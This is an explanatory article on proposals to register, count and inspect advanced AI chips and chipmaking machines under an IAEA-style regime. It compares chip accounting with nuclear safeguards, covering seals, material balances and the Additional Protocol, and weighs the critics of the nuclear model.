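# IAEA-style safeguards for AI hardware: registering and monitoring advanced chips and the machines that make them

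## Chips, chipmaking machines and the idea of controlling them

IAEA-style safeguards for AI hardware are a proposed system of international accounting for the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and for the machines that make those chips. The proposal is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Owners would declare their chips, an outside body would keep the count, and inspectors would check that count against the chips on site. As of December 2026, no such system exists for chips. There are only national export controls, chiefly American, which require companies to get permission before sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses.

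The comparison with the IAEA became common in 2023. In May, the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like an IAEA, and in June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in favour of the idea. Both statements were short and included little on what inspectors would count. Researchers who developed the idea mostly settled on counting chips, because of what the chips do and how few firms can make them.

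### What an AI chip is

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, consists mostly of large tables of numbers. To run one, a computer multiplies tables together. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that can be computed independently, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work at the same time. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed mainly for these multiplications. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, has dedicated units for them called Tensor Cores and draws up to 700 watts. A phone's processor can do the same arithmetic, but it must also handle many other tasks and run on a small battery.

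A gaming card is more similar to the H100. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* specifications also list Tensor Cores, so arithmetic alone does not distinguish the two products, but their memory and connections do. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips right beside the processor and supplies it with 3.35 terabytes of data a second. The gaming card has 32 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory. The H100 also has NVLink, a direct link to neighbouring chips that carries 900 gigabytes a second, which the gaming card lacks.

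Both features matter because leading models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding it would take thirteen H100s, and training needs additional working memory. The chips must constantly pass intermediate results to each other, and a slow link leaves their arithmetic units idle.

Developers also need many chips to finish training in a reasonable time. A training run that keeps 25,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip more than 6,000 years. A run of that size is realistic and, by now, modest. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an estimated 10,000 chips for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and a reported 25,000 of a newer type for GPT-4 (2023). It attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to the use of more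 chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to better chips. A few dozen stray chips can run a capable model but would take far too long to train a leading one, so most proposals focus on large pools of chips.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers spend a year or more designing a chip such as the H100, simulate it, and send the finished layout files to a factory that Nvidia does not own. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. By the end of 2025, these five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity.

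Other estimates put Nvidia's share far higher. IAPS gives it 80 to 95% of the market, but leaves out Google's chips, known as TPUs, because Google rented them out from its own data centres instead of selling them. This omission matters because controls on sales do not cover chips that their designer keeps, and Google has many of them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

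The factory that makes an advanced AI chip almost always belongs to TSMC, in Taiwan. Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and repeat, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer holds a grid of identical circuits. Some proposals would count these machines as well as the chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

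TSMC took 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures cover all types of chips, but TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US export controls and now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Inspections at TSMC would therefore miss Huawei's chips, which made up roughly 6% of the 2025 total in Epoch AI's data.

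Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). These firms ship stacks of memory chips to TSMC, which cuts the processor wafer into individual chips, tests them, and mounts each working processor next to its memory on a shared silicon base. This last step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

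Packaging looks like the best stage at which to give each chip an identity. The wafer lines that make AI processors also make iPhone processors, so a wafer count includes both. The packaging lines handle far fewer other products. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, and over 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value.

After packaging, the supply chain spreads across more companies. Server makers mount the H100s in groups, commonly eight to a machine, with ordinary processors and networking. Taiwan's Foxconn had about 40% of the AI server market in late 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Supplier Foxconn Posts Record Q3 Profit as AI Fuels Growth* (2025). Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the market researcher IDC, found that contract manufacturers selling directly to data-centre operators took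 53.9% of all server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 60.6% a year earlier. Branded makers were gaining on them. Dell was the largest branded maker in the third quarter of 2025, with 8.3% of all server revenue, followed by Supermicro with about 4% (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025).

Some servers then go directly to the company that will run them, and others pass through resellers first. Although a handful of firms handle nearly every chip up to packaging, nobody knows for certain where a given chip is a few months later. Neither chip exporters nor US officials had any reliable way to tell who held an AI chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

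### Counting in H100-equivalents

A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation is a multiplication or addition on numbers stored in one byte each.) Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

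The rate has to be the "dense" one, which counts every operation. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as large, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Nvidia's H100 page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second on that basis, and the dense rate is half that. A treaty limit that did not specify which rate to use would be ambiguous by a factor of two.

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates the conversion to H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI owns its chips and the AI company Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page estimates that it holds 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100. A B200 counts as roughly two and a half. The total is 150,000 + 50,000 + 76,000 = 276,000 H100-equivalents from 230,000 chips.

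Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, Colossus 2 holds about 440,000 chips, all of recent types, which come to 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. It has fewer than twice as many chips as Colossus 1 but four times the computing capacity. Converting to H100-equivalents matters because a limit written as a number of chips would allow more computing capacity each time a faster chip came out.

One weakness of the unit is that it ignores memory, so the H200's extra memory adds nothing to its score. This matters a great deal for some work, such as running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, using a measure that also counts memory and the links between chips, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. An inventory can switch to a better unit later if it records the model of every chip,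 but not if it keeps only totals.

### Why hardware

In February 2024, nineteen authors at OpenAI, the University of Cambridge, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and other institutions published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest early case for governing AI through its hardware. The paper compares computing power with the other inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and skilled people) and with the trained model that results. Only computing power rated high on all four of the properties that make something governable.

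The first is detectability. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with conspicuous cooling and power lines, and the paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres worldwide in 2023 in the same size class as the one that trained GPT-4. Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are quantifiable because people can count them and measure their speed. The last property is a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, most of all TSMC and ASML.

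The claim that large AI data centres can be detected has held up fairly well since. Epoch AI used satellite images, cooling equipment, permits and company statements to estimate that Colossus 1 held 230,000 chips. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a deal for the whole site and gave the number as over 220,000. But the breakdown by chip type came from a public post by Elon Musk, so the match is weak evidence of what an outsider could learn about an owner who wanted to hide. Sastry and colleagues concede that a data centre could be underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal what the chips are computing.

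They also concede that the amount of hardware needed for any given capability keeps falling as algorithms and chips improve, and that some narrow but dangerous models never needed much. An inventory that covers only large holdings would miss more of the relevant hardware each year unless its threshold came down, and each reduction would bring in more owners with no connection to the risk. They advise leaving out small-scale computing. Their paper lists an international chip registry as one of twelve possible mechanisms, and they say they disagree about which of them, if any, would be desirable.

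### Licensing, registering and inspecting

Discussions of chip control often conflate three activities that serve different purposes. Suppose an American exporter wants to send 10,000 H100s to a cloud company in a country to which such exports require a licence. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the order is worth $340 million, and it fills 1,250 servers of eight chips each.

The exporter first applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. Officials consider the buyer and the stated use, and they approve. Six months later, the cloud company quietly sells 2,000 of the chips to a buyer BIS has not vetted. The resale may well be illegal, but the licence file still shows 10,000 chips and one approved buyer. The check on the buyer is also not hard to evade. CNAS notes that a shell company costs a few thousand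 dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but can take investigators years to expose.

The accuracy of a chip register depends entirely on what owners report. A register might list the serial number, owner and location of 10,000 chips, with a law requiring both buyer and seller to report any sale. If only one reports it, the entries conflict and someone can ask why. If neither does, the register still lists all 10,000 chips in their old racks.

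Inspectors check those reports against the chips on site. Suppose an owner has reported 10,000 chips but has only 8,000. An inspector who compares the chips with the reported list will find that 2,000 are missing, which would not be apparent from looking at the hall alone. Inspectors need to read serial numbers as well as count the chips, because an owner who expects only a count could borrow 2,000 chips for the week.

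Even a correct count shows only which chips were there on the day of the visit. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. To catch this, inspectors have to return unannounced or leave monitoring devices in place, as the IAEA does with its seals and cameras.

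The difference is greatest if the 10,000 chips never leave the United States, because then nobody applies for an export licence. According to the customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's data, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A register with inspections would cover that capacity, while export controls do not.

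## How the IAEA keeps track of nuclear material

The IAEA has kept a register of nuclear material and carried out inspections since the 1960s, but only for uranium, plutonium and thorium. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

In practice, bomb makers use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel during use, and a reprocessing plant can extract it by dissolving the spent fuel. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant is therefore much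 closer to a bomb than one that only runs reactors on imported fuel.

The inspectors' authority comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Its five nuclear-weapon states are the members that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article III, every other member must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The five have no such duty, but each has volunteered some civil plants for safeguards, partly because other countries worried that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The IAEA chooses which of these plants to inspect.

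In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines diversion under these agreements as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". A state can therefore face consequences for failing to explain where its plutonium went, even if inspectors cannot prove that anyone is building a bomb.

### From the first declaration to the yearly count

A state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. It also describes each plant, including the layout, the route material takes through the building and how the operator measures the material. Inspectors visit to check the description against the building. These accounts exclude uranium ore. Full accounting begins once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

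The IAEA uses the plant descriptions to define material balance areas. An area can be a whole reactor or one part of a factory. The operator must be able to measure all the nuclear material that crosses the area's boundary, and all the material inside it during each count.

Whenever material crosses a boundary, the operator records the transfer and the government sends the IAEA an inventory change report, due within 30 days of the end of the month. The report identifies each batch, the date, and the areas that sent and received it. A transfer between two areas should appear twice, once from each end, and the IAEA matches the entries. Every quarter, it sends governments a list of international shipments and receipts that it could not match. The list leaves out only very small amounts, such as less than about 16 grams of plutonium.

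These entries add up to a running total, the book inventory. About once a year the operator counts the material actually present and lists every batch, and IAEA inspectors visit during the count or shortly afterwards. At a reactor, inspectors count the fuel assemblies, read their identifying marks and use radiation detectors to check that they are not dummies. At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, they weigh containers and take samples for laboratory analysis.

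Inspectors also visit between the yearly counts. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but they can make some visits with no notice. A plant could borrow material from another plant to hide a shortage, much as a chip owner could borrow chips, so inspectors sometimes visit several plants at the same time. At some fuel factories, the operator posts its stock figures to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. Inspectors arrive on random dates to check the figures against the stock, so the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows that anyone is coming.

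The IAEA reports the results of each inspection to the government, usually within 60 days, and later states how much material it could not account for in each area. Once a year it draws a conclusion about the state, and the director general reports that conclusion to its Board of Governors.

### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so a careful bomb maker could use less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

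The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the necessary factories exist and the rest of the bomb is ready. These conversion times underlie its long-standing timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
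|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the IAEA's goal for detecting a loss is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet the goal and still discover the loss after the metal parts were finished. The goals also rest on the assumption that the state is ready to build a bomb. Few states are, so the IAEA now adjusts its inspections to each country's capabilities.

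### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, the operator closes the balance for each area with one equation:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose an area opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its books show 520 kg. If the count comes to 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

The meaning of those 3 kg depends on the form of the material. For separate items, such as fuel assemblies or chips, the difference should be exactly zero, and any other result points to a mistake or a theft. Bulk material almost never balances to zero, because some of it sticks to pipes and filters, and every scale and laboratory test has some error. The difference can even be negative, which means the operator appears to have gained plutonium.

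The IAEA's glossary lists the expected measurement error when a plant closes its material balance, based on operating experience collected in the 1970s. The error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. For stores of nuclear waste, it reaches 25%.

At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance annually, an uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is one standard deviation, so honest operators would often report a gap of that size. To avoid accusing them, the IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm at around 1%. If errors follow a normal distribution, only a gap of more than about 186 kg (2.33 standard deviations) would then raise an alarm. Someone who took 80 kg over the year would have roughly a 9% chance of triggering it.

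Closing the balance more often helps. In a month the plant would handle about 667 kg, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg, so a large sudden theft would stand out. Frequent balances do less against slow theft, because some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, recur every month and add up. Inspectors therefore also need to watch the material, and a comprehensive agreement allows them enough time. The formula in the standard agreement would limit inspections at this plant to about 2,700 inspector-days a year, enough for seven inspectors on site every day.

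### Seals, cameras and cloth wipes

An IAEA seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last visit, but it does not keep anyone out. The simpler type closes a loop of wire or optical fibre and has a unique number and unique markings, which inspectors check on site or at headquarters. The electronic type monitors its own loop, logs every opening and can sometimes report remotely. Inspectors must also examine the container, since a thief could leave the seal intact and cut through the back.

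Cameras record what happens when no inspector is present, for example at the pools where reactors store spent fuel. Together, seals and cameras save inspectors a lot of work. Once inspectors have measured the contents of a store and sealed it, they can check the seal next time instead of measuring everything again. If the seal is broken, they must measure the contents again, though the break may be accidental and does not prove theft.

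The IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, Xinhua reports. It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In the early 2020s, its regular budget for safeguards was roughly €150 million a year, about half the release price of 10,000 H100s.

Environmental sampling can reveal undeclared activity. Enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic particles on walls and equipment, and they are very hard to clean away. An inspector wipes a surface with an ultraclean cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles on the cloth. If a plant claims to enrich uranium only to 5%, it would have to explain a particle enriched to 60%. Contamination could produce the same result, so inspectors work in pairs, only one of them handles the cloth, and they can test-wipe their own hands and clothes before entering. The IAEA collected nearly 1,000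 samples in 2025, counting wipes and other samples together.

### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Until 1991, the IAEA concentrated on material that states had declared. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers, and its inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of which had operated at Tuwaitha itself. Earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings there, because routine inspections cover only agreed points in declared plants.

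North Korea's initial declaration was false. In May 1992, the government declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium and told the IAEA that it came from a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant. One plutonium isotope decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The samples indicated several operations over several years. In early 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

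The inspectors caught the false declaration within months, which is a strong argument for sampling. But they could not force entry to the waste sites or establish how much plutonium North Korea was hiding.

South Africa posed a different problem. Its government was cooperating, but the material balance equation needs an opening stock, and no outsider had ever measured South Africa's. The country had built six bombs in secret and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs only in March 1993, more than a year after inspections began. Inspectors had to reconstruct years of production from the enrichment plant's operating records. Their first calculations left an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235, but by September 1993 they had concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

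The reconstruction took about two years, even though the programme was small and the IAEA had access to the plant and its records. Without that access, the IAEA would have had to rely almost entirely on the government's account. A chip register started today would similarly lack records of the chips made before it began.

### The Additional Protocol

Safeguards had to test whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1992 the Board began requiring states to give the IAEA a preliminary design for a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In May 1997 the Board approved the model for a much broader agreement, the Additional Protocol.

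A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the buildings on each nuclear site, factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and exports of that equipment, as well as its nuclear material. The first declaration is due within 180 days. Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which lets them visit places outside the agreed points in declared plants, normally at 24 hours' notice. While inspecting a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other building on it at two hours' notice. This partly closes the gap that Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha.

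The Additional Protocol also limits the inspectors. They are not allowed to check every declaration systematically. A state can ask to restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets, provided that the inspectors can still resolve their question. Inspectors cannot collect samples across a wide area until the Board has approved the method. Each state also decides whether to accept the Additional Protocol.

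The extra access allows the IAEA to reach a stronger finding, called the "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities, including any it did not declare. According to the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. The 45 states without an Additional Protocol could not receive the broader conclusion.

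Nearly three decades after the reform, the IAEA could give its full assurance for about 41% of the states with comprehensive agreements. This does not mean it suspected the others. Many have hardly any nuclear material, and some of those still use a form of agreement published in 1974 that exempts them from most reporting and from inspections. In 2025, the IAEA announced that it could no longer draw any conclusion for the states still using that form.

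### Iran in late 2026

Iran is a case in which inspectors lost access. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

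The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the plants that the strikes had missed, but not to those that had been hit. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June, the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, argued that it required Iran to admit inspectors, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to do so. Grossi wanted to start by checking whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing, Kelly reports.

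That visit had still not happened by mid-November. Inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, as reported in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

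The timeliness goal for this kind of uranium is one month, and inspectors had been shut out for seventeen months. The seals may be intact, but they are useless until inspectors can check them. Even after inspectors return, they may struggle to tell whether missing uranium was removed or was scattered or buried by the bombing. Iran's agreement with the IAEA remained in force throughout, so the IAEA had the legal authority to inspect but lacked access.

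### Export lists that trigger safeguards

The nuclear system combines inspections with controls on suppliers. Article III of the NPT forbids all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, from supplying nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use unless safeguards apply to it. The same condition covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the material that can go into bombs. The treaty does not list that equipment, and exporters had an interest in interpreting the phrase narrowly.

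In 1971, a group of supplier countries began meeting under the Swiss chairman Claude Zangger to agree on a list of exports. The Zangger Committee's list became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. If a company wants to sell a reactor vessel to a non-nuclear-weapon state, for example, its government must first make sure that IAEA safeguards will cover the reactor's fuel. Inspectors then keep accounts of the fuel, and the buyer cannot get the vessel without accepting this accounting.

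In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines date from 1978. Its own trigger list also covers related technology, and the guidelines add conditions on physical security, on resale and on exports of enrichment plants. A second list covers dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also contribute substantially to building a bomb. Neither group belongs to the IAEA, and member governments apply the lists through their own export laws.

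Governments that have accepted the Additional Protocol report their exports of listed equipment to the IAEA every quarter. The reports also cover some materials above set amounts, such as more than 30 tonnes of reactor-grade graphite sent to one country within a year. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery if that state has accepted the protocol too. If the reports showed that a country with no declared enrichment plant was buying centrifuge parts, inspectors would question the purchases.

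Safeguards that rely on reports can miss smuggled equipment. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had parts made in countries where export officials were not looking for them. Libya's programme became public in 2003, after Western intelligence services infiltrated the network and intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts.

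## Which nuclear inspection tools carry over to chips

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that IAEA staff use to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and asked whether each could have an AI version. Most writers on an "IAEA for AI" instead discuss whether to copy or reject the agency as a whole.

The tools fall into three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect themselves, and everything else, such as news reports and tips from other states. The IAEA compares the streams, so to go undetected a false report has to match both the inspectors' measurements and the public record. For each tool, Krawec looked for one counterpart in AI model development and another in computing hardware, then considered four kinds of feasibility. Technical feasibility depends on how complex the tool would be to build, and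 institutional feasibility on whether one actor could set it up alone or many states would have to cooperate. Political feasibility depends on who would want the tool and be able to introduce it, and temporal feasibility on whether that would take a year or decades.

### An easy tool, a harder one and an inventory

Krawec examines three of the 24 tools in detail. The first is the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts by keyword and updates twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, each spending between five minutes and an hour a day on this. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and hardware shipping records. Krawec rates this as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's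 consent. That seems right, since Epoch AI already does part of this by publishing data on chip sales and data centres.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as shipping routes or trade in uranium ore concentrate, and can report more often. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Krawec would have them add incident reports, announcements of their participation in outside audits, and summaries of the computing they used. The parallel is imperfect because a state's voluntary reports supplement compulsory ones that inspectors can check, while most of what an AI company publishes is not backed by compulsory reports of that kind.

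The third tool is the Physical Inventory Listing, the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant operator draws up at each count. Krawec's counterpart is a "hardware inventory report", in which a data centre would confidentially report its chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment to an international body. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound but rates its feasibility as low, because no such body exists to compel companies to file.

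Only the lowest-rated of the three tools would produce a full count of chips. Its problem is political, however. How well the count would work if governments agreed to it depends instead on how chips differ from uranium.

### Chips and uranium compared

In one respect, a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. Both machines make the dangerous product, which is bomb-grade uranium for a centrifuge and a trained model for a chip. IAEA accounting mainly follows the material, but inspectors have counted machines too. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges at its Natanz plant, and the IAEA checked that Iran complied. With AI, inspectors would have to rely on counting machines because a trained model is a file and can't be weighed.

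Scarcity makes new chips easier to count. Uranium ore is fairly common, but bomb material is scarce because enrichment and reprocessing are difficult. Chips are also scarce because they are difficult to make, and even fewer companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), which proposes an international AI agency, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

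Chips are also separate items, so inspectors avoid the measurement errors that make a reprocessing plant's accounts uncertain. The remaining errors are clerical, but they still matter in a large register. If 0.1% of the entries in a register of 20 million chips were wrong, 20,000 chips, enough to fill a large data centre, would have incorrect records.

**Detection at a distance** is harder with chips. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and processing them leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, treat this as a basic difference from AI. They are right about chips in a crate, which a radiation detector at a port will not pick out. Wiping a server for samples will not show what it computed last year either.

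A working data centre is easier to find, because it needs a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the computing capacity that fits below 10 megawatts keeps rising.

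**Ageing** mostly makes chips easier to safeguard than nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so inspectors still have to account for plutonium made in the 1970s. Chips become outdated much sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, and the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock of computing power also grew 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up about 6% of it in three years. A register could therefore start with poor records of old chips and still cover most computing power fairly soon. But an old H100 is as fast as when it was new, so a hidden stock of them could still be dangerous.

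Civilian uses make a count of chips less informative, though no harder to carry out. Klyman and Piliero (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) argue that nuclear inspectors benefit from a hard line between peaceful and military activity, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. There are exceptions, since some research reactors use highly enriched uranium and France reprocesses fuel commercially. Still, uranium enriched to 60% at an ordinary power plant would be a clear warning sign. An inventory of H100s would give no similar warning, because the same chip can train a translation program or a dangerous model.

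**The number of owners** makes inspection easier at the top of the market and harder at the bottom. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world total at 20.2 million advanced AI chips and trace 15.7 million (78%) to a particular company. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If these were held in groups of 1,000, inspectors would have about 3,400 more sites to visit, over twice as many as the IAEA covers now. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI had catalogued held only 15% of all the chips.

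The most serious difference is that the number of chips needed to do harm isn't fixed. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so 8 kg will still be a sensible threshold in 2050. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

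How quickly inspectors would have to act is also unknown. The IAEA assumes that a state needs at least a week to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some important changes, though the most dangerous activities might take months. A yearly count would do little to catch the faster changes.

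### The case against the nuclear model

Critics mostly accept that inspectors could count chips but doubt that this would control AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the broadest case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025), arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to the bomb. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but the strategic value of AI increases gradually with performance, so there is no obvious point at which controls should begin. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

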